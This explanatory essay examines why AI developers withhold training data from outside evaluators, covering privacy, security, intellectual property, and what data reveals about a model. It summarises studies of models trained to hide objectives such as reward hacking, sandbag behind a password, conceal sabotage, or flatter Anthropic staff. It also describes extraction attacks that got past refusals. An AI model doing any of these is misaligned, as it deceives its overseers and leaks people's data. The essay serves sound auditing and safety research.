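# Why AI developers are reluctant to share training data with outside evaluators: privacy, security and intellectual property

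## Training data, evaluators and kinds of access

Training data is everything an AI model learns from. For the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, it consists of trillions of words, smaller sets of examples and exercises, and sometimes the conversations of earlier users. The companies that build these models keep most of this data private. They let outside evaluators test the models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, but the evaluators almost never see the data.

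Developers usually cite personal information in the data, security, and the commercial value of their methods as reasons for not sharing training data. The strength of these reasons depends on which data is involved and what the evaluator is asking for.

### What a model learns from

Training happens in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next piece of text in a huge collection called the pretraining corpus. Much of the text comes from the web. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest models' datasets contain tens of trillions of words. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains hundreds of trillions before filtering.

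Open models give a better idea of the size of training data because their makers publish the details. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At four bytes per token, that is about 23.7 terabytes, which fits on one or two large hard drives. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need roughly thirty thousand years to read it all. An evaluator could therefore carry away a corpus of this size but would have to search it or sample from it.

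Many developers then add a shorter stage with more carefully chosen material, including long documents. For Olmo 3, this stage used about 150 billion tokens. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the long-document part used 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger.

Post-training data turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, or 180 gigabytes, which is less than one percent of the pretraining figure. Part of this data consists of worked examples. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) used 3.25 million single-turn examples, each a request with its answer, along with many smaller sets. One of those had 130,000 examples with a hostile instruction hidden inside a document, to teach the model to read such instructions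 without obeying them. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) trained a model on much longer examples, roughly 100,000 records of an AI agent working through extended tasks. The average record ran to 45,000 tokens, about the length of a novella.

The rest of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also builds open models, trained one of them first on tasks with answers that software can check, then on long software-engineering jobs, and then on human preferences (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026). The tasks can be quite elaborate. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA had a "teacher" model write the kind of question a financial analyst might ask about the official filings of large American companies. The model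 in training had tools for searching and parsing the filings, and had to give an answer supported by sources.

Such tasks take up very little storage. The LLMON experiments used about 169,000 practice prompts in all. The tasks can still be very expensive, because each one may need its own software environment and method of checking answers. In an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year.

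The last kind is user logs, which are stored records of what people typed to a model and what it answered. They count as training data only where a company trains on them. The papers on open models don't show how large these logs are, which depends on how many people use a product and how long the company keeps the records.

### Who the evaluators are

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, describes a small field of outside evaluators. It includes private nonprofits and businesses, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, which often specialise in one risk. It also includes two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Academic researchers do a great deal of evaluation too, but historically most of them studied models whose developers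 had made the data and inner workings openly available.

It also matters who pays the evaluator. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish external auditors, whom the company hires, from third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and independent nonprofits, whom it does not hire. Most writing on AI evaluation calls both groups "third parties". Both have generally had to rely on the developer's goodwill to get more access than an ordinary customer.

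### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

The standard vocabulary for what evaluators get comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

An evaluator with black-box access can only send the model inputs and look at its outputs. That can be enough to examine whether an application produces unlawfully discriminatory results, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. For instance, the evaluator could submit pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the answers. Casper and colleagues are more cautious because a system can pass simple statistical tests like this and still have a bias in its underlying reasoning.

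White-box access opens up the model itself: its weights (the numbers that training sets), its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a particular input), and the ability to train it further. Casper and colleagues illustrate the gain with sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Suppose an evaluator worries that a model will change its answers once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. Black-box testing can only pile up examples in which it did or didn't. With white-box access, the evaluator can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier can't do it, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way. (Between the two lies grey-box access, a partial view of the internals.)

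Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: source code, documentation, the company's internal test results, and training data. It helps evaluators trace where a problem came from. Researchers inspecting widely used public datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. Full white-box access to a closed model would not have let them do this, because the weights are not a readable copy of the data. Casper and colleagues list the evaluation of data among the techniques that remain impossible even with complete access to a model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* also classes training data as outside-the-box, though it includes some kinds of further training in that category too.

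Cen and Alur think full access to the training process is often unnecessary. They argue for black-box access as the minimum, partly because the behaviour it uncovers is certainly the system's own, and partly because one standard test can be used on many differently built systems. They concede that evaluators can't learn from black-box tests what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. Many questions about training data are about those intentions and practices.

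Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a developer trained its model. The deepest arrangements they knew of, with METR, Apollo Research and the two government institutes, were limited to testing through an interface, some non-public documents, a view of the model's written-out reasoning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, one staff interview, and private assurances from the company on specific points. Where they found nothing published, they relied on their own experience. This is informed testimony, not a survey, but several of them work for evaluators and would know if such access were common.

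Access has widened since then, though mostly not to training data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) still describes most outside evaluations in September 2026 as tests of a model through an interface. It also describes the first two cases of evaluators working inside a company with access closer to an employee's. In March, METR looked for holes in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved during a security incident. Neither project was intended to examine the models' training data.

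### The reasons developers give

The most compact statement of the developers' case comes from two organisations that would like to see more access. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* and a matching post by EleutherAI introduce a joint demonstration in which an evaluator searched a private dataset without being able to read it. OpenMined is a nonprofit that writes software for this purpose, and EleutherAI is a research group that hosted the data. Developers hold back training data, user logs and their development methods, the two groups explain, because of three risks:

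- invading the privacy of the model's users, or of people who appear in the training data;
- compromising the security of the AI system;
- revealing valuable intellectual property.

Both posts call these concerns "valid", but they are summarizing them second-hand, and OpenMined has some interest in presenting the obstacles as real but solvable, since its software is meant to solve them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) also says that developers had "justifiable concerns" about exposing commercial secrets, personal information, and AI systems that others could misuse. Several of its main contributors worked at OpenAI at the time, so developers were partly describing their own concerns. The same passage warns that such concerns become a problem when they give companies a motive to evade scrutiny.

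NTIA made a similar list in 2024, after collecting public comments, but grouped the risks differently. It put both trade secrets and companies' controls against misuse under security. It listed privacy separately, because an evaluation might reveal people's sensitive records. The remaining risk was to researchers, whom a company might pursue for breaching copyright, a contract or its terms of service.

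"Security" means different things in these lists. In 2020 the concern was that somebody would misuse a powerful system. NTIA's concern is the loss of secrets and safeguards, and OpenMined's is damage to the system itself. A leaked corpus might cause some of these harms and not others, so the word is of limited use unless the specific harm is stated.

The developer's own legal position gets much less attention. OpenMined and EleutherAI mention "legal" and "cost" concerns only in their closing paragraphs and don't explain them. Charnock and colleagues say more directly in their September 2026 paper that developers may worry that on-site evaluators will find improprieties, and that the findings will damage the company's reputation or end up in court.

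### Publishing, showing and answering

Arguments about access often run together three different things a developer could do with its data.

A developer could publish its training data, as NVIDIA did with part of the material behind *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), including 173 billion tokens of code from GitHub and a collection of post-training datasets. Anyone, including competitors and attackers, can now download and study this data, and NVIDIA has no practical way to recall the copies.

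A developer could show its training data to an evaluator in confidence, so that the public sees only the evaluator's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues proposed this in 2020. Auditors would get privileged, secured access to private information and then report on whether the company's claims were accurate. Experts in American patent cases have long worked in a similar way. They inspect the other side's source code on its own secured computers, take no copies away, and leave a log of every visit.

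A developer could instead keep the data and answer questions about it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale for this kind of access. At the lowest level, the developer names the topics and websites it excluded. At the middle level, it gives the share of the data that is "dual-use", meaning useful for both harmless and harmful purposes, and estimates how much of that its filters missed. At the highest level, it describes in detail how it collected and filtered the data, and lets the evaluator run approved queries on the datasets. At the lower levels, the evaluator has to trust the developer's answers without being able to check them.

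The three reasons weaken at different points along this range. The privacy objection fades quickly as requests get narrower, since publishing a corpus exposes everyone named in it, while stating that a small percentage of it deals with virology exposes nobody. The commercial objection remains almost as strong even when an evaluator asks only for such percentages, because a competitor could learn something from them without seeing a single document.

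## What training data shows that a model's outputs do not

The weight these objections deserve depends partly on what evaluators lose without the data. They lose a lot on some safety questions, but on others they can learn most of what they need by testing the model.

### Hidden objectives

A hidden objective is a goal that a model learns in training but does not reveal when asked. Researchers use auditing games to test methods for finding such goals. One team deliberately trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

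Many later auditing games build on one from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means seeking high marks from whatever grades it instead of doing what its developers want. They did this by training it on documents describing the behaviour, then trained it further to conceal the objective. Three of the four teams that investigated found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho present the result as a matter of access in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), noting that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team with only black-box access did not.

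The successful teams had the model's weights as well as the data, and only four teams took part, so the result is weak evidence that the data made the difference.

In a July 2025 rerun of the game, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replaced the human teams. An agent could chat with the model, look for meaningful patterns in its activations, and search the training data by meaning instead of exact wording. In one published run, the agent suspected from the activations that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing. Single agents solved the game 13 percent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42 percent. Both the activation tools and the data search were key to winning. However, Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so the percentages may overstate the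 agents' ability. The game also suited a data search unusually well, because the training documents described the behaviour that the agents were looking for.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, come closer to separating the value of the data from the value of the model. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), and a malicious customer can use this to remove its safeguards. Egler and colleagues built an AI auditor to distinguish eight malicious fine-tuned models from five harmless ones, and varied what it had access to. They scored it partly by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen malicious case as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 if it guesses).

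| What the auditor could use | AUROC | Malicious cases caught, at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| A standard test with harmful requests | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Questions, data, and a harmful-request test adapted to the data | 0.865 | 47.7% |
| All of the tools | 0.811 | 56.2% |

An auditor who could only ask questions did hardly better than chance, because several of the models misbehaved only when a request came in a particular form. An auditor with access to the training data could see that form. Without the data, an evaluator could test such a model for weeks and never try the right kind of request.

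This is good evidence for giving auditors access to post-training data, but weaker evidence for giving them access to a pretraining corpus, because an auditor can read or summarise a customer's whole dataset but not trillions of words. Even the small datasets sometimes looked harmless, for instance when only one percent of the examples were harmful.

Evaluators who have a model's weights but not its training data can fail to detect deliberate underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors didn't know how the models had been trained. After 160 person-hours of questioning the models and examining their activations, they classified one of the five correctly and wrongly accused all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and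 permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly. Nobody tested whether giving them the training data would have helped, but it probably would have, since examples that pair good answers with a password and poor answers with its absence are easy to notice.

*AuditBench* adds another reason to want to know how a developer trained a model, because an evaluator who doesn't know the method can't tell how reassuring it is to find no hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI agent look for the behaviours without the training data. The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat and 58 percent with the most effective extra tool, which had the model continue many different scraps of text. Tools for inspecting the model's internals did less well. Success also varied greatly with the training method.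 Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training in concealment, but only 22.2 percent on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training.

One of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everybody else. The agent rarely noticed this by chatting with the model, but found it in 29 of 32 runs when it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The tool helped because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which in effect recovered a little of the training data.

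Evaluators need the training data much less when a model does not conceal its behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a human auditor working with an AI agent correctly distinguished three saboteurs from two harmless models by behaviour alone. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage.

Researchers planted the flaws in all these games, usually with brief extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results on planted behaviours may not apply to those that arise naturally. A natural flaw might not come from a distinct set of documents, in which case searching the data would be less useful than it was in the 2025 game.

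### Illegal and abusive content

A model's outputs don't show whether its training data contained illegal material. An image generator that produces abusive pictures may have learned from real ones, or it may have combined things it learned separately.

LAION-5B is an open dataset of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Stable Diffusion, a popular series of image generators, was trained on parts of it. In September 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began looking for child sexual abuse material in the dataset. According to Fortune (2023), another researcher had become suspicious after seeing keywords in the image descriptions.

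The search described in Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) relied largely on hashes, short digital fingerprints of files. Child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also match a similar picture. Thiel then used classifiers and searches for similar images to find possible abuse images that weren't yet in the databases. The researchers did not view the abuse content, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and its Canadian counterpart confirmed them where possible.

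404 Media reported that researchers found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM in the dataset, of which outside parties had validated 1,008. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the researchers searched about 32 million entries, or about half of one percent of the dataset, and called the validated number "a significant undercount".

The nonprofit behind the dataset, also called LAION, withdrew it in December 2023 and published a cleaned version in August 2024. It removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations and a list from Thiel (LAION, 2024). LAION considers 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links are probably dead, and on that basis it rejects claims of many thousands. The limit covers only images the organisations already knew about.

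The 2,236 links are one in every 2.6 million in the dataset. A person who read a random sample of a million captions would probably find none of them, so this kind of check has to cover the whole dataset.

LAION had filtered the dataset before releasing it, but the filters missed these links. LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them, and an outsider did find the links. But openness also made the problem harder to fix. According to the Stanford announcement, an open dataset is difficult to clean or recall when no central authority hosts the data. A closed developer could run the same hash check on its own machines and give an evaluator the number of matches, but the evaluator would need some assurance that the check had covered the entire corpus.

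### Dangerous knowledge

Evaluators also want to know whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. One safeguard is to remove the relevant text from the corpus before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full corpus and others on filtered versions.

The filter first checked documents against a list of biology terms. About 92 percent contained too few of the terms to raise concern and were kept. The strictest version removed all the rest. A less strict version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the later stage of pretraining. It kept many of the harmless ones, so that stage lost about 5 percent of its documents instead of 9. The filtering added less than one percent to the computation used for training.

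O'Brien and colleagues then asked the models about biology related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. On questions where a model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their knowledge of other subjects. The filtered models were also resistant to learning the missing material when the researchers trained them on it for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps.

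To compare filtering with one of those later safeguards, the team took a model that had learned the biology and trained it to suppress that knowledge. Under ordinary questioning, it did about as poorly as the filtered models. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression but had no such effect on the filtered models. An evaluator who can only ask questions could easily mistake the suppressed model for a filtered one, which would matter a great deal if the developer later released the weights or someone stole them.

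An evaluator who can train the model further can run the same experiment and tell the two apart without seeing the data. The data is more useful for checking a developer's claim to have filtered it. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned such filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the results.

Some developers of biological models have disclosed at least the categories of data they excluded. The data for Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), and the data for ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The same paper cites experiments on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters in which filtering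 reduced unwanted knowledge more in the larger models. It leaves open whether this holds for biological models.

Researchers who have the training data can also trace a piece of knowledge to its source. *Bergson* (2026), which introduces software for such tracing, retrained a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, mostly hazard-related biology, and estimated how much each token had contributed to the model's score on biosecurity questions. Removing the tokens with the highest estimates hurt performance about 21 times as much as removing tokens at random. A developer could use such estimates to build a narrower filter that keeps more of the harmless biology.

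Removing hazardous information from the training data doesn't make a finished product safe. The filtered models could still use such information well when it was in their context, as it would be if the product could search the web.

### Test questions in the training data

Evaluators measure many abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. If the questions and answers are also in the training data, the model may have memorised them, so a high score is poor evidence of ability. This problem, called benchmark contamination, often happens by accident because people post benchmark questions online and developers collect training data from the web.

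To check for contamination, an evaluator usually breaks each test question into overlapping runs of, say, thirteen consecutive words and searches the training corpus for each run. A question with a match counts as contaminated. The evaluator then scores the model separately on the contaminated and clean questions.

Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions also appear in a model's training data. The model answers 190 of those 200 correctly and 480 of the other 800, so it scores 67 percent overall but 60 percent on the questions that were not in its training data. If the two groups are equally hard, contamination has added seven points to its overall score, and a rival model that scores 64 percent without contamination is better despite ranking lower.

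The two groups may not be equally hard. Questions that circulate widely online could be easier than the rest, so it helps to see how a model that never trained on them does on both groups. The check also misses questions that someone has reworded or translated, and it can wrongly flag a question that quotes a famous speech when the corpus contains the speech but not the answer.

The safety risk from training on test material depends on the test. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge looks more dangerous than it is, so its developer will probably be too careful. Training on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests makes the model look safer than it is. For refusal tests, the post-training data is the most important to examine, because a developer who trains on examples resembling the test can raise the score without changing how the model behaves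 elsewhere.

Evaluators can avoid much of the problem without seeing any training data. They can write new questions and keep them private, or ask about events after the model's "knowledge cutoff", the date when its training data supposedly ends. Cen and Alur warn that a single cutoff date can hide large differences in how up to date a model is on different tasks, and suggest that audits of data disclosure could encourage developers to publish more detailed dates.

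A test score can be misleading even when a check finds no overlap between the test and the training data. On the four-option biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They had to drop the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

### Why data alone is not enough

The main objection to relying on training data is that nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from it. Cen and Alur point out that the same data can produce many different models, depending on the design of the network, the learning algorithm and many settings. Those models may differ in accuracy, fairness and how well they handle unusual inputs. A dataset that underrepresents a group of people gives evaluators a reason to test the model for bias, but it doesn't show that the model is biased. For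 the same reason, Cen and Alur doubt that strict rules about the contents of training data would work, since a developer could follow them and still end up with a harmful model.

They give an example from Facebook, although they use it to make a point about training procedures. Around 2017, the company's News Feed algorithm began giving emoji "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". This spread more emotional content, and Facebook's own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor could have studied every post and reaction without learning about the weighting.

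For some audits, more testing of the model is the better investment. Goyal and colleagues measured how accurately an automated auditor could estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals did. (When they write of the auditor's "data", they mean those queries. They didn't test access to training data.)

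Cen and Alur's argument counts against using data in place of testing the model, but few evaluators want to do that. They can usually query the model already and are asking for the data as well. A harder problem is that the data can look harmless even to an evaluator who reads all of it. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through text unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical case, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train a second model on the numbers, and it sometimes starts to express a love of cats. The paper links the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on to the model, so the effect may be less of a concern for other kinds of training.

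*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that where subliminal learning does occur, reading the data for its meaning won't reveal it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that even an investigator who traced the behaviour to the right numbers in the data would not understand how the two were connected. In those experiments, the model's internals were more informative than its data, and the researchers could uncover the planted preference by comparing activations from before and after training.

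## Personal data of users and of people in the corpus

Training data contains personal information about the developer's users and about people who never dealt with the company. Users typed things into the company's own product. Information about the others comes from web pages that a crawler copied, such as forum posts they wrote or local newspaper stories about them. The privacy objection to sharing training data is much stronger for users' chats than for scraped pages.

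### People in scraped pages

A pretraining corpus contains whatever people have put on the open web about themselves and each other, including CVs, obituaries, court records and forum posts about illness. Open datasets provide the best evidence of how much personal data is included. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Rachel Hong and colleagues examined 0.1 percent of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They found images of credit cards, passports and birth certificates, along with more than 800 job applications they could link to real people. Some applications mentioned a disability or the result of a background check.

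The developer had no dealings with the people in the corpus and promised them nothing, but they may still have had expectations. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that the norms of the setting in which someone shared information continue to apply to it. On that view, a woman who describes a miscarriage in a support forum hasn't agreed to every later use of her post just because the page didn't require a password.

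Some developers also own social networks or video sites and can train on what people posted there. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give Facebook, Instagram and YouTube as examples. They expect that even a private transfer of such data could meet legal opposition in Europe.

An evaluator's access to ordinary web pages adds little harm, because anyone can already find a page that is still online with a search engine. But a corpus can preserve a page for years after its author deletes it. A good search tool run over the whole corpus could also bring together a person's old username, employer and medical posts from seemingly unrelated sites in seconds. Most of the added risk therefore comes from searching by name and from making copies. A developer can forbid both in a contract or provide a search tool that doesn't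 allow them.

Privacy can also be a reason to open the data. When NTIA asked for public comments, some people argued that individuals should be able to request access to AI datasets to find and report their own personal information.

### Users of the product

People tell chatbots about their symptoms, debts and marriages, and paste in contracts and medical letters. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) lists files, credentials and payment information among the things users entrust to the company. A single log often runs to more than 5,000 words and may include addresses or passwords, according to OpenAI's description in The Decoder. OpenAI made both statements while arguing against handing over logs, but there is little reason to doubt them.

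Unlike people whose words appear in scraped web pages, users have been told something about how their words will be used. OpenAI trains on consumer chats unless the user opts out, but by default does not train on data from business customers or from developers who use its API. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumer users to choose whether it could train on their chats. It keeps the chats of users who agree for up to five years. When users who decline delete a chat, Anthropic normally erases it from its systems within 30 days. Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats.

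These policies mostly concern the developer's own use. A user who leaves the training setting on has agreed to help improve a model, which isn't the same as agreeing to let a government institute or a nonprofit read the conversation. A developer could add evaluators to its privacy policy, but that would do little to cover the chats it already holds. Even consent to training is disputed. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports on a proposed class action from October 2026 alleging that OpenAI trained on the chats of millions of young users without valid consent.

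Exposing user chats can also do more harm than exposing public web pages. A chat about an affair or an abortion isn't on any public page, so an evaluator who reads it learns a secret, and a leak could end the user's marriage or get them fired. Evaluators can do much of their work without such records, including checking whether a developer filtered virology out of the pretraining corpus or whether benchmark questions got into it. But they need some view of real conversations to study misuse or how a model treats people in distress.

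### Why removing names is not enough

Removing names from data before sharing it with outsiders does not always hide people's identities. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries for research, with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters at the New York Times soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people with the surname Arnold.

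A chat usually reveals more about a person than a list of searches does. For example, a user might write that she is the only vet in a named village, that her son started at the local school in September, and that she is thinking of leaving her husband. Anyone in the village would know who wrote this, but a program that looks for names, addresses and phone numbers would leave the message unchanged because it contains none.

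Software can also look for such clues, with mixed success. OpenAI runs a model called Privacy Filter over the chats that its contractors review. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI warns on its page for the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's "memories", which sometimes indicates where in the world the person lives and what else they have used ChatGPT for.

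Stronger filtering can also remove the details an evaluator needs. To hide the vet's identity, the filter would have to remove her job, the village and the school, and perhaps the marriage as well. What remained would then be useless to an evaluator studying how the model advises people about divorce.

### What a random sample exposes

Evaluators seldom need to read everything. Suppose that 0.1 percent of the documents in a corpus contain private details, and that an evaluator reads a random sample of 10,000. The expected number of documents with private details is

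10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

If one document in a thousand contains private details, an evaluator who reads 10,000 documents chosen at random will almost certainly see at least one that does. The chance of seeing none is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. But the evaluator will see only about ten such documents on average, out of ten million in a corpus of ten billion.

The 0.1 percent figure is only an illustration, and the rate in user logs is probably much higher. If one chat in ten contained something private, the same sample would expose about a thousand private chats. A filter that caught 95 percent of them would miss about 50.

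This makes a blanket refusal hard to defend for scraped text. Ten exposures do little harm if the reader has signed a confidentiality agreement, takes no copies and isn't looking for anyone in particular, and a developer could reduce the harm further by filtering the sample first. NTIA notes that researchers usually already have procedures for handling sensitive data, such as collecting less of it, obscuring the sensitive parts before storing it, and submitting their plans to an ethics board. A sample is enough to estimate what share of a corpus is medical or machine-written text, but finding material as rare as the abuse images in LAION-5B takes an automated search of the whole corpus.

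### Models can leak their training data

A model may repeat parts of its training corpus even if the developer keeps the corpus private. Memorisation means that a model's weights store particular training passages, and extraction means getting the model to reproduce them. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which a researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50.

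Models choose their words partly at random, so one attempt can miss a passage that the model has memorised. If the model produces the passage with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A passage that a model produces once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63 percent chance of appearing within a thousand attempts, and a 95 percent chance within three thousand. An attacker who can query the model cheaply and repeatedly can therefore extract passages that an ordinary user would be unlikely to see.

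The first large demonstration of training data extraction was on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 pieces of text and picked out 1,800 to which the model seemed to give unusually high probability. They confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Of these, 46 contained people's names, not counting news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. OpenAI helped by checking the candidates against its dataset, an early example of a developer answering questions about its data without handing it over.

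*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises later work, which found that larger models memorise more and that models are more likely to memorise passages that appear more often in the training data. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, had memorised at least one percent of its training data.

Developers train their commercial models not to recite training data, but researchers have repeatedly got around this. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a while it began to produce training data instead. For about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages. Nearly 17 percent of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses. They didn't have OpenAI's corpus, so they assembled roughly ten terabytes of web text to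 check for matches, and could not recognise anything that ChatGPT had memorised from other sources.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract whole books from four commercial models from 2025. They gave each model a short passage from a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Their score is the share of the book that the model reproduced nearly word for word in long blocks. For the first Harry Potter novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.8 percent and Grok 3 scored 70.3 percent, without the researchers having to bypass any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 produced text only after the researchers tried many garbled versions of the request until one worked. Claude then scored 95.8 percent, while GPT-4.1 soon refused to continue and scored 4 percent. All four models have since been superseded, and these results don't show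 how much their successors leak.

A test can appear to extract training data that the model has not memorised. If a user pastes in a paragraph and tells a model to repeat it, the model will comply whether or not the paragraph was in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends running each test on two sets of text, one from the training data and a comparable one from outside it. If the model reproduces both equally often, the test has not detected memorisation.

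Leaks like these weaken the case for hiding a corpus from evaluators, though less than the Harry Potter result might suggest. The novel is all over the web, whereas a private person's address may appear in a corpus only once, and models are much less likely to memorise text that appears only once. An evaluator reading the corpus would see the address, which most users could never get from the model. But someone has to measure how much personal information a model reveals, and this is far easier with the corpus, as Nasr and colleagues spent much of their effort making up for not having it.

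### What European law asks before data goes to an evaluator

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, including information that is already public. It sets conditions on giving such data to an outside evaluator but doesn't prohibit it.

The developer first needs a legal basis for the transfer. Asking everyone in a web corpus for consent is impossible, so it would probably rely on "legitimate interests". It would have to show that it has a real and lawful interest, such as checking a model for dangerous flaws, that the transfer is necessary for that interest, and that the interest outweighs the interests and rights of the people in the data. Necessity is the hardest part to show when sending a whole corpus, because regulators would ask why the data had to leave if the evaluator could get the same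 answer by running a search on the developer's computers. Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion, politics and sex life, which are all common subjects in both web text and chats.

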